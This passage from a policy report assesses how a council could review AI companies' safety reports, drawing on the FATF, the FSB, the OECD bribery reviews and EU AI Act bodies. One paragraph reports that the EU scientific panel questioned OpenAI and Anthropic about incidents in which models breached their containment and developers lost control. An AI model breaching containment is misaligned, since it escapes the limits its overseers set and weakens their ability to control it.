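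Until 2025, the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation had no penalty beyond bad publicity. In February 2023, the European Commission publicly criticised Twitter's first report under the code's new version for being short on data. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October, left the code in May. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton replied that the company's obligations remained, because the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, would bind it from August.

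Since 1 July 2025, the code has been a formal code of conduct under the DSA. Signing is still voluntary, but the largest platforms must now pay for a yearly independent audit that covers the commitments they have signed. The Commission can treat compliance with the code as a sign that a platform is dealing with its risks. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the DSA itself.

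Some platforms responded to the prospect of legal force by promising less. Shortly before the change, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, found that large platforms signed up to about 31% fewer measures in early 2025 than in 2022. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta wrote that it was still evaluating whether the code's practices applied to its products, given the policy changes it had announced in January 2025.

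Outside researchers have assessed the platforms' reports. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, reviewed the first reports under the stronger code and found that the platforms had only partly complied, with many answers lacking information the form asked for. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), which covers the first half of 2024, describes a persistent gap between what platforms promised and what researchers could confirm. By then, the platforms had been using the form for more than a year, so unfamiliarity no longer explained the gaps.

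Outside researchers made these assessments without the taskforce's help. That is encouraging for a council, since a good form lets independent readers find what is missing. But platforms still had not filled in all the missing answers after researchers had pointed them out for several years.

### The case against bodies of this type

MSI Integrity studied 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies, including GNI and the EITI. Its July 2020 report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, argued that such initiatives had failed to protect people from corporate abuses. The people companies might harm rarely have seats, so NGOs from richer countries speak for them. Monitoring is too weak to detect abuse, and victims seldom get compensation. The report found little evidence that the initiatives had improved people's lives and warned that governments may use them as a reason not to regulate.

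Daniele Gosteli of Amnesty International had already told researchers that voluntary schemes use up NGOs' resources and "often result in a compromise around the lowest common denominator". She thought the most powerful participants, usually companies, dominated the decisions.

Parts of the criticism fit GNI and the disinformation code well. GNI has no seats for ordinary users, and its voting rules let company members block a penalty. The platforms that signed the code chose which commitments to accept. The criticism fits the EITI less well, because the EITI's board suspended a government partly for silencing civil society.

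Supporters of these bodies answer that 40 initiatives are too varied to judge together. Baumann-Pauly, Nolan and colleagues (2017) had already separated groups that only share good practice from bodies that set and enforce standards for a single industry. They studied GNI and the Fair Labor Association, which monitors clothing factories, and argued that bodies of the second kind have great potential to become legitimate. One of them, Michael Samway, was a founding member of GNI's board and a former Yahoo executive, according to the author note in Samway (2014), in *The Internet, Human Rights, and the Private Sector*. A co-author also prepared the GNI case study, so it is better evidence of how GNI was meant to work than of its results.

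Voluntary schemes do not always take the place of regulation, though the fear that they will is reasonable. The disinformation code became part of a binding system. GNI also expects its assessments to help companies prepare for laws that require them to check their effects on human rights, and it has already assessed Orange, which is subject to such a law in France. Neither example proves that the voluntary scheme brought the law about, and in the EU's case the Commission wanted both the code and the law.

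MSI Integrity accepted that multi-stakeholder initiatives can help companies and critics learn from each other and build trust, but it objected to relying on them to hold companies to account. Da Mota and colleagues asked for a council that would advise and collect good practice, which is closer to the role MSI Integrity accepts.

### Where the comparisons break down

The EITI's best tool depends on the payer and the recipient each keeping a record of the same payment. An accountant with no knowledge of mining can then see that one recorded $100 million and the other $92 million. When an AI company tests a model for dangerous abilities, usually only the company keeps a record. The nearest equivalent is an outside tester's own account of a test, which a reviewer could compare with the company's. Even if the two accounts agreed, the test could still be a poor one.

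The EITI also judges countries, which need loans and investment and can't move elsewhere. Its reviewers can threaten a government's reputation with lenders. Nobody has yet shown that an AI company's customers or investors would react the same way to a poor Hiroshima report.

GNI assessors can read both a government's demand, which is usually in writing, and the company's reply, which is on file. There is often no such record of an AI safety decision. If a team considered a further test and decided not to run it, nobody may have written that down. Companies and NGOs in GNI also both oppose excessive government demands for data. An AI company's critics would be asking the company itself to spend more or delay a product, so meetings of an AI council would probably be less friendly and the companies less open.

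EFF's objection applies to AI better than GNI's methods do. A council would be most interested in tests of whether a model can help with weapons or serious hacking, but developers and government institutes have good reasons to keep the details secret. The council could end up approving a company without having examined the risks that matter most. It could borrow Human Rights Watch's proposed approach and look at visible signs, such as whether the company lets outside testers publish their conclusions, but it would still have to tell readers which risks it could not examine.

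The disinformation code gets much of its force from the DSA, and the Hiroshima process has no equivalent. If a company leaves the OECD's scheme, no shared law applies in its place, although some national rules might. However, outsiders can test a released AI model without the company's permission, whereas researchers need a platform's cooperation to measure how many people saw a false story. A council could therefore compare some of a company's claims about its released models with independent test results. This would not help with models that companies use only internally, or with decisions they make before a release.

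## How have reviews elsewhere become common policy across countries?

Da Mota and colleagues wanted a council's findings to help G7 and OECD countries bring their AI policies closer together. Councils of companies and campaigners have little record of changing the law in many countries at once. Bodies made up of governments and financial authorities have a stronger record, and three of them, none of which reviews AI companies, used different routes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rates countries' defences against money laundering and lists the countries whose defences are weak. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities, had a group of companies write recommendations on climate reporting, and a standard-setter later turned these into rules that countries could adopt. In the OECD Working Group on Bribery, states that signed a treaty examine how well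 the others enforce it.

### How the FATF reviews a country

The G7 founded the FATF at its Paris summit in 1989. Like the Hiroshima process, the FATF is not based on a treaty. Its secretariat works at the OECD's headquarters, but the OECD doesn't run it. The FATF's 40 members and its regional partner bodies form a network of more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026), and nearly all of them have promised to apply the same standards.

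The standards consist of 40 Recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers, and keeping track of who really owns a company. Experts from other countries review a country against these standards in a *mutual evaluation*. They read its laws, visit for about two weeks to interview officials and banks, and draft a report for the full membership to debate and adopt.

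The reviewers rate each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance is whether the necessary laws and institutions exist, and reviewers rate it for each of the 40 Recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Effectiveness is whether the system works, and they rate it from high to low on 11 "Immediate Outcomes", such as whether criminals lose their profits. A country that requires banks to identify their customers but never inspects a bank could do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

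Poor ratings can put a country on a path to a public list. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives four results that each trigger a closer review:

- one of the two lowest ratings on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations
- one of those ratings on at least three of six key Recommendations, which include customer checks and the reporting of suspicious transactions
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two rated low
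- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes

The country then has a year to fix its problems. If it doesn't fix enough of them, the FATF draws up an action plan with deadlines, the government commits to the plan at a high political level, and the country goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The country has to report regularly on its progress, and once it completes the plan, reviewers visit to check that the reforms are working. The members then decide by consensus whether to take the country off the list.

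FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (June 2026) listed 22 jurisdictions. The FATF removed four on 30 October, leaving 18. A separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and the FATF asks countries to take countermeasures against the first two.

Côte d'Ivoire shows how the process works when it goes well. The FATF listed it in October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the government strengthened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and increased prosecutions. By June 2026 the FATF considered the reform plan substantially complete, and it removed the country in October after a visit. The process took two years, not counting the evaluation and grace year before the listing.

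### Why a list without legal force has an effect

The FATF can't fine anyone, so a listing hurts a country through the reactions of banks, investors and other countries' regulators. The European Commission, for example, considers FATF listings when it decides which non-EU countries are high-risk, and EU law requires banks to make extra checks on business with those countries. American banks have more discretion. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that their duties come from US law, and that a listing doesn't by itself require extra checks on every customer with a link to the country. But a bank that has to understand its risks will look harder at payments from a listed country, and some banks will decide that the business isn't worth the extra work.

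In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Kida and Paetzold (2021) found a "large and statistically significant" fall in the money flowing into gray-listed countries. The average fall was an estimated 7.6% of GDP, according to Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose from its inclusion in financial crimes grey list*.

That number is very large and probably too high. Listed countries are often in trouble for other reasons. Investors would be wary of Syria, Yemen and Haiti, for example, even if the FATF had not listed them. Kida and Paetzold used a machine learning technique to estimate the effect of the listing itself, but no method can account for every reason money leaves a country.

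A study from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published a listing, and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. This comparison is better at excluding slow-moving causes such as a war, but it would miss any money that left earlier because investors had read the poor evaluation and expected a listing. The two studies may define flows differently, so the gap between them could be smaller than it looks. Both found that listing reduces flows, and a finance minister can act on that without knowing the exact amount.

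### Box-ticking and unfair pressure

The share of countries with satisfactory laws and regulations under the FATF standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022), which summarizes the FATF's stocktaking. But many countries still struggled to prosecute major cross-border cases or to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. On one of the FATF's 11 outcomes, only 9% of countries met the standard, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*.

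Critics call this box-ticking, and the figures are consistent with that. But they could also reflect a delay, because a parliament can pass a law in months, while police and courts need years to build cases. The FATF added the effectiveness ratings in 2013 because it had seen countries pass reviews with laws they barely used, and without those ratings outsiders would have seen only the 76% figure.

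The complaint about unfair pressure is older. The FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, named 15 countries and territories. None of them were members, so the rich countries that wrote the rules were punishing places that had no vote on them. Members including Türkiye and South Africa have since appeared on the grey list, but none of the 18 places still on it in November 2026 was a member.

Poor countries also find the standard much harder to meet. In the world's least developed countries, reviewers gave low ratings to 84% of the outcomes they assessed, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* (2026). At that rate a typical country would have about nine low ratings out of 11, and six are enough to trigger a review. The FATF has responded by making such countries less likely to be listed unless they pose a serious risk, and in October 2026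 it agreed on assessments adapted to countries with little capacity, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen were still on the list a month later.

Some governments have also used the rules as an excuse to restrict charities. The FATF began studying these side effects in 2021, and in its latest statement on Myanmar it asks countries not to let extra controls disrupt humanitarian aid or money that migrants send home.

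### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 in response to the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with international bodies such as the IMF. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The secretariat in Basel is small, and officials whom members lend to the FSB's committees do much of the work.

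Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on standards to address them, often drafted by a specialist body such as the Basel Committee, which writes capital rules for banks. Each member then applies the standards under its own law. The FSB reports to the G20 on which countries have carried out which reforms. It also organises peer reviews, in which officials from several members examine either one country's system or one topic across all countries.

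Bankers' pay is an early example. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board adopted principles that asked banks to delay part of large bonuses, so that bankers would lose money if their deals later went wrong. In 2010 and again in 2011, it reviewed how its members had applied the principles.

The officials who agree on a Financial Stability Board (FSB) standard usually also write or enforce the rules at home. A central bank governor who accepts a capital rule in Basel can often apply it without a new law. Supporters of international AI rules have used the FSB as a model, most recently in a 2026 proposal. But few of the officials who attend Hiroshima process meetings have comparable powers over AI companies.

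### From climate recommendations to a global standard

The Financial Stability Board's work on climate reporting is the closest match to a review council, because its reviewers read companies' voluntary reports. Banks and investors wanted to know which companies were at risk from floods, heat or a sudden rise in the price of carbon, but companies reported these risks in incompatible ways, if at all. In December 2015 the Board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, chaired by the businessman and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg.

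The task force's members came from companies that write climate risk reports, investors who use them, accounting firms and rating agencies. Governments and campaign groups had no seats. In June 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. For instance, it recommended that companies describe how their boards oversee climate risk and publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The headings resemble themes in the Hiroshima questionnaire, but the questionnaire's 39 open questions are much harder to track than 11 disclosures.

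Every year from 2018 to 2023, the task force used software to search the public reports of more than 1,000 large companies for each of the 11 items. It published the share of companies that disclosed each item, by region and industry, but didn't rank companies. According to its last survey, 58% of companies disclosed at least five of the items in their reports for 2022, up from 18% two years earlier. Only 4% disclosed all 11. One of the items companies most often left out was whether their strategy would survive different climate scenarios, which investors would probably have found especially useful.

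This was a test of completeness, one of the four tests for a review council. The software could find a passage about emissions but couldn't tell whether the figure was right. The increase also wasn't all due to the task force, because some countries were already making such reports compulsory. New Zealand passed a law in October 2021, and Britain required its largest companies to report from April 2022.

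The survey results did give governments an argument for compulsory reporting. Voluntary reporting was spreading but far from complete, and investors still couldn't compare companies. In June 2021 the G7's finance ministers supported moving towards compulsory climate reports based on the task force's recommendations.

That November, the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that most countries use, took the decisive step of creating the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). In June 2023 the ISSB issued a general standard for sustainability reports, IFRS S1, and a climate standard, IFRS S2, which includes all 11 recommended disclosures. Both took effect for reporting periods from January 2024, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). The FSB disbanded the task force in October 2023 and asked the IFRS Foundation to take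 over the monitoring.

A recommendation from Bloomberg's group had no obvious place in a country's laws, but regulators already knew how to adopt an IFRS standard because they had done it for company accounts. Stock exchanges and auditors were also used to the process.

### How many countries adopted the standard

The ISSB cannot impose its standards, so each country decides whether to adopt them in full, adopt them in part or only permit companies to use them, as Linklaters' *Countries adopting ISSB standards* explains. The IFRS Foundation counted more than 20 jurisdictions using or moving towards the standards in May 2024, 30 in November 2024 and 36 by mid-2025, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards*.

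ESG Post's *36 jurisdictions align with ISSB sustainability standards* reports that only 17 of the 36 jurisdictions had settled their approach, and 14 of those had committed to full adoption. Fourteen is still a lot for two years, but a council could claim similar uptake on much weaker grounds by counting countries "moving towards" its recommendations.

Some governments have since pulled back. According to One Stop ESG (2026), Brazil replaced its compulsory rule in June 2026 with one that lets companies explain why they haven't reported, and the EU has greatly reduced the number of companies covered by its sustainability rules. New Zealand, one of the first countries to legislate, doesn't plan to make its version of IFRS S2 compulsory until 2033.

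The United States never adopted the ISSB's standards. Its securities regulator wrote its own climate rules, then proposed rescinding them in May 2026, according to BDO's *Sustainability Reporting Jurisdictional Update* (2026), although California law still requires climate reports. American companies that operate abroad will have to follow other countries' versions of the standards. So a common standard can make rules compatible without making them uniform or permanent, which is roughly what da Mota and colleagues meant by interoperable policies.

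### The OECD Working Group on Bribery

The OECD's own experience with peer review matters most for a council it might host. Its Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since February 1999, requires states to punish companies and individuals who bribe foreign officials to win business. The convention's 46 parties, the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries, all sit on the Working Group on Bribery and must undergo its reviews.

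OECD (2024) describes four phases of review. Phase 1 examines whether a country's laws meet the Convention's standard. Phase 2 examines whether the country has the structures to apply them, and includes a visit. Phase 3 concentrates on enforcement and weaknesses found in Phase 2. Phase 4, which began in 2016, looks at enforcement and the recommendations the country has not yet carried out.

Two other countries lead each review. The country under review answers a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes a call for outside submissions. The lead examiners and OECD staff then visit the country, usually for two to four days in Phase 4. They talk to prosecutors, judges and officials, and also to companies, campaigners and academics. The examiners write a draft report, and the whole group discusses it.

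The group then adopts the report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't veto it but has the right to have its views included in the published text. The OECD publishes the report in full, and the country has to report back within 24 months on what it has done about each recommendation.

If a country keeps failing, the group can ask it for more frequent reports, write to its ministers, invite its ambassador to a meeting, or send a high-level mission. It can also warn publicly that companies from that country may deserve extra checks. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) shows that most of these steps are routine. At one meeting in March 2025, the group agreed to write to the Norwegian and Spanish justice ministers and rejected Poland's action plan as insufficient. It also invited Denmark's ambassador to its next meeting because Denmark's reports were late, and Denmark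 apologised.

OECD reviews have helped to change laws. In 2008 the OECD group warned that Britain's outdated bribery law might lead business partners to make extra checks on British companies. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010, which made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery. British reformers had wanted a new law for years, but the OECD's pressure gave ministers a reason to hurry because it threatened companies' reputations. Australia created a similar offence in 2024.

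### What decades of reviews did for enforcement

By the end of 2024, the 46 parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). Sixteen parties had reported no convictions or sanctions of any kind.

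A few countries account for most of the total. OECD (2022) published figures for each country up to the end of 2021:

| Country | Share of world exports | Individuals sanctioned | Companies sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 122 | 155 |
| Germany | 7.3% | 354 | 12 |
| Japan | 3.3% | 13 | 2 |
| France | 3.2% | 23 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 3.1% | 25 | 16 |
| Ireland | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
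| Mexico | 1.9% | 0 | 0 |
| All 44 parties at the time | 64.0% | 687 | 264 |

The United States had sanctioned 59% of the companies, and Germany 52% of the individuals. The German number is inflated because it includes cases that prosecutors closed after the accused met conditions such as a payment to charity, and some of them were for related offences. A zero doesn't necessarily mean that a country neglected enforcement. Iceland has few multinational companies and may have had no cases. But Mexico is a large exporter, and it still had no foreign bribery investigation under way in March 2025.

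Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, has called the group's monitoring the "gold standard", a description the OECD often repeats. But its *Exporting Corruption 2022* found that only two of 47 large exporters, Switzerland and the United States, were actively enforcing their laws against foreign bribery. Another 38 had limited enforcement or none. Both judgments can be right, because reviewers can report weak enforcement accurately for decades but cannot make prosecutors open cases.

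Follow-up reports show the same thing for individual recommendations. Spain received 70 recommendations in 2022, and by the time of its follow-up it had fully carried out 15, partly carried out 21 and not carried out 34, according to National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Belgium changed its laws after its 2013 review, for example by protecting whistleblowers, but over the next 12 years it convicted only five individuals and sanctioned no companies, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*.

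The group also has little power over its most important member. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery. Other members voiced concern at the March meeting and asked the United States to report back in June. The Justice Department issued new guidance that June and in November announced its first corporate settlement since the pause, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026). Nothing suggests that the working group's concern brought enforcement back. A council that reviewed AI companies would have a similar weakness, because most leading frontier developers are American.

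There has been some progress. The parties sanctioned about 17 companies a year from 2022 to 2024, up from fewer than 12 a year before that. But the number of individuals they sanctioned fell from about 30 a year to 22.

### How the three routes compare

| | FATF | FSB and its climate task force | OECD Working Group on Bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Political commitment, no treaty | Charter without legal force | Treaty |
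| Who is reviewed | Countries | Countries in peer reviews, companies in the climate surveys | Countries |
| Who reviews | Experts from other countries | Officials from other members; for climate, a group from business and finance | Two lead countries and OECD staff, then all members |
| Penalty | Public listing, which makes banks and investors more cautious | Publicity; later, national law | Letters, missions and public warnings |
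| Speed | About two years from listing to reform in Côte d'Ivoire | Seven and a half years from the task force's creation to the ISSB standard | Two years from the warning to Britain's new law; some countries still have no cases after more than 20 |
| Step that changed national rules | Listing, with an agreed action plan | A standard-setter that regulators already relied on adopted the recommendations | Repeated public reports that the country could not veto |

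The treaty behind the Working Group on Bribery made less difference than one might expect. The FATF has no treaty and has probably changed national behaviour faster, because a grey listing costs a country money and a letter to its justice minister doesn't. But the treaty does make the Working Group's reviews compulsory, so a country like Denmark has to keep taking part when it would prefer to let the matter drop.

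### What a review council could copy

Consensus minus one, which sets aside only the objection of the party under review, is the easiest feature to copy and one of the most useful. A company would see the draft, correct errors and have its reply printed, but it couldn't veto the report. An ally on the council still could, so a council with several company members might prefer a majority vote. The OECD already applies consensus minus one to the member governments that fund it, so its refusal to judge the Hiroshima reports probably has more to do with its mandate than its skill. Its members could change that mandate.

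A council could also publish a fixed list of items each year with the share of companies that report each one. The climate task force kept the same 11 disclosures throughout its existence, so readers could track how reporting changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index lost that advantage when it replaced most of its indicators in 2025. The tick-boxes in version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework would make such a survey easy to compile, and companies that dislike rankings would have little reason to object.

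The bribery group's follow-ups would suit the yearly Hiroshima reports. If the council made five recommendations to a company, the company's next report could state which it had carried out fully, which in part and which it had rejected, with reasons. The council would then publish the counts, as the OECD does for Spain. This would work only for companies that keep filing, and several from the first round have not.

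The FATF's separate ratings for laws and results would be harder to copy. A council could also rate the two separately, but reviewers working from public reports would mostly see a company's policies and committees, which are its equivalent of laws. FATF assessors can question banks and police during their visit. A council would need companies to agree to something similar, and those with weak practices would be the least likely to agree.

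A voluntary council could publish the names of companies that had failed to act on its advice, but it couldn't copy the effect of the FATF's grey list. Banks pay attention to the grey list because regulators expect them to consider country risk, whereas nobody expects a hospital or an insurer to check an AI supplier against a list from the OECD. Until some buyers or regulators expect this, a company on such a list would lose some reputation but perhaps no customers. It could also leave the scheme, while a country can't get off the grey list by withdrawing.

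A council would also struggle to copy review by peers. Norwegian and German prosecutors can examine a third country's bribery cases without gaining a commercial advantage from what they learn, and they know their own countries will be reviewed too. Google's engineers would be excellent judges of OpenAI's safety tests, but OpenAI would have good reason not to show them anything its competitors could use.

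## Who would sit on the council, who would pay, and what could it see?

Many of the people best able to judge an AI company's safety tests work for one of its rivals, or did until recently. A council would therefore have to balance expertise against independence when choosing members, and it would face similar trade-offs over funding and access to confidential evidence. Da Mota and colleagues left these questions open. The EU has had to settle them to enforce its AI Act, so its arrangements are the nearest precedent, although an advisory council would lack the EU's legal powers.

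### How the EU divided the work

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

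A *scientific panel* of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The Commission appointed them for two years on 1 June 2026 after a public call for applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity and can't send a substitute. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the members, who include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most work at universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research or civil society.

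The panel can't demand anything from a company directly. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 people) to ask for a company's documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the European Commission can send the request, and only the lead member and those helping with the task may read the reply. The panel can also, by majority vote, send the Office a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. The Office has to evaluate the alert but may close it without acting.

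On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It then added questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to account for every case in which a model had breached its containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. The panel acted quickly for a body less than six months old, and the companies had reason to take its questions seriously because they came through a regulator with the power to fine. When the members first met in person on 23 November, they were still discussing the scope of the panel's own first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

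Interest groups sit in a separate Advisory Forum, which has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). EU agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats. In November the members elected one co-chair from the Portuguese AI company Starkdata to represent commercial views and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

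Companies also have their own taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Its members are the signatories of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Meta is not among them, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Office must call a meeting at least once a year and publish a summary, subject to commercial confidentiality, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. The taskforce had met four times by July 2026. It helps signatories apply the Code consistently, while the AI Office remains responsible for judging them.

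The EU has separated people whom a multi-stakeholder council would bring together. Its system is too new to show whether separating them works better. Even with legal powers, the EU mostly has to rely on what companies say they do. Uuk reports that in November three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, told EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them.

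### Filling the seats

A 12-seat council could give three seats each to governments, companies, civil society and researchers. Every group would have a say, and governments would probably pay more attention to a body they sat on. But members who represent a group tend to bargain. If a company member thinks outside testers need three days with a model and a campaigner thinks they need ten, they might settle on six without any scientific basis for that number.

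Independent experts who serve in a personal capacity are better suited to that question, but whoever appoints them can shape the verdicts through the choice of experts. Their expertise may also be too narrow. A dozen machine-learning researchers might assess a test of a model's hacking ability very well but overlook a conflict of interest, such as a safety team that reports to the head of sales.

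A third design combines a small expert panel with a wider advisory forum. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a version of this before the UN had created its panel. In that version, 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft an annual report. One advisory council of companies and another of civil society groups would meet the experts at least three times a year and comment on the draft. Either council could add a footnote to the report by unanimous agreement.

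Footnotes would suit a review council, because companies could record an objection without changing the verdict. Morse and colleagues also propose letting a council of 40 governments amend the experts' text by a two-thirds vote, to give governments a stake in the result. That may be tolerable in a summary of research, but it would suit a review of a named company less, because governments could trade votes to protect their national champions.

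In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the General Assembly appoints them on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They write a yearly assessment of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but, unlike the EU's panel, do not help a regulator investigate companies. A panel appointed by nearly 200 governments has broad legitimacy, but governments would probably fight much harder over its members if it were going to criticise particular firms.

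The combined design seems most plausible for a review council because the council's two main jobs need different people. One job is writing the checklist of what companies should explain, and everyone affected has a reasonable claim to help with that. The other is judging whether a company's answer meets the checklist, which requires people with technical skill and no stake in the result.

A council could draw its forum members from existing groups. Countries that support the Hiroshima process belong to its Friends Group, which added a Partners' Community of 16 founding organisations in February 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP says it is among the first civil society members.

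### How companies could come to dominate

Companies could control a council without holding a majority of the seats. A large developer can send a lawyer, a policy specialist and an engineer who runs the tests under discussion, all on salary. A campaign group may send one person who covers AI and three other subjects. The developer's staff will read every paper and offer to draft the difficult passages, and other members will often welcome the help. The OECD task force that shaped the questionnaire already had this imbalance, as most of its members were companies.

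Experts can depend on AI companies in subtler ways. An academic who studies advanced models may need early access, computing credits or research grants from the companies that build them, and may hope to work for one later. Even an honest academic in this position may hesitate to write a harsh review.

*Recusal* means that members take no part in decisions where they have an interest. For company members, it has to cover more than their own employer's reports. If OpenAI's representative sat out only the review of OpenAI's report, they would still be judging Anthropic, a competitor. The simplest rule is that employees of AI companies never vote on any company's verdict, though they could still advise on the checklist and explain how a test works. Morse and colleagues take a similar approach for their working groups, which could include up to three experts with industry ties out of 15 to 20.

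*Voting rules that require support from each group* can let a few members block a verdict. If every decision by the 12-seat council needed the votes of at least two of the three members from each group, two company members could block any criticism, much as company members of the Global Network Initiative's board can block a penalty. Two campaigners could also block any praise. The same rule works well for the checklist, because it prevents any group from rewriting the standard alone. For verdicts on companies, a simple majority of reviewers without a conflict of interest would be safer, with "cannot tell" as the result if there is no majority.

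*Paid civil society seats* would narrow the gap in staff time. The money should come from the council's general budget, since a seat that one company sponsors would defeat the purpose. Payment rules can also steer which work gets done. In the EU, the Commission pays panel members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requested. Members may also start work on an alert themselves, but the regulation provides no fee for that, so a freelancer at a small non-profit may not be able to afford work that an expert with a generous employer can.

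*Published interests* help outsiders judge whether members are independent. EU panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other interests, including relevant ones in their close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The ban on jobs and contracts covers only the term of office, so a member could join a developer right after leaving. A council could require a year's gap before and after a member's term, but that would rule out some of the best candidates because many experienced evaluators have worked for a developer. A shorter gap with full disclosure might be a fair compromise.

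### Who would pay

A council needs money for staff, reviewers' time and secure storage. Every source gives it a reason to go easy on somebody.

| Source | Incentive it creates | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Government contributions | To avoid embarrassing a paying country's leading company | Commitments for several years, with a cap on any one country's share |
| Levy on all companies that report | To keep the largest payers in the scheme | A levy that the law requires |
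| Fee from each company under review | To please the client | The council picks the reviewer and sets the fee in advance |
| Foundation grants | To emphasise the risks that donors care about | Several donors, published grants and no conditions on topics |

The levy is attractive because the companies that create the risks would pay for the scrutiny, but the amounts are hard to set. Suppose the council cost $2 million a year. If the 35 organisations in the second round of reports shared this equally, each would pay about $57,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, but a consultancy with nine employees would stop reporting. If the five largest developers paid 80% between them, each would pay $320,000, which they could easily afford. But the council would lose 16% of its budget whenever one of them left, and in a voluntary scheme a company unhappy with its review could stop reporting and paying at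 any time.

Regulators avoid this problem because companies can't opt out. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the European Commission charges the largest platforms a yearly fee for supervising them. A council could copy this only if governments made reporting compulsory.

Foundations can move faster than governments and don't have domestic companies to favor. But grants end, and a council that must apply for renewal every two years will be careful not to annoy its donors. Some wealthy funders of AI safety work may also own shares in AI companies, so the council would need to ask donors the same questions about conflicts of interest as it asks its members.

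Government money is probably the least bad option, and it is how the EU pays for its panel. But it makes the experts dependent on the department they advise, which provides part of their pay. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre also supply the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. A council hosted by the OECD could become dependent in the same way, because the OECD wants companies to keep filing reports and might discourage reviews that drive them away. Giving the chair the right to hire staff and publish without the host's approval would help.

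### What reviewers could read

The easiest option is for the council to read only public material, so that nothing can leak and anyone can check a verdict against the same text. But reviewers would often have to answer "cannot tell", and they might be too generous, as METR's experience with Anthropic's unpublished material suggests.

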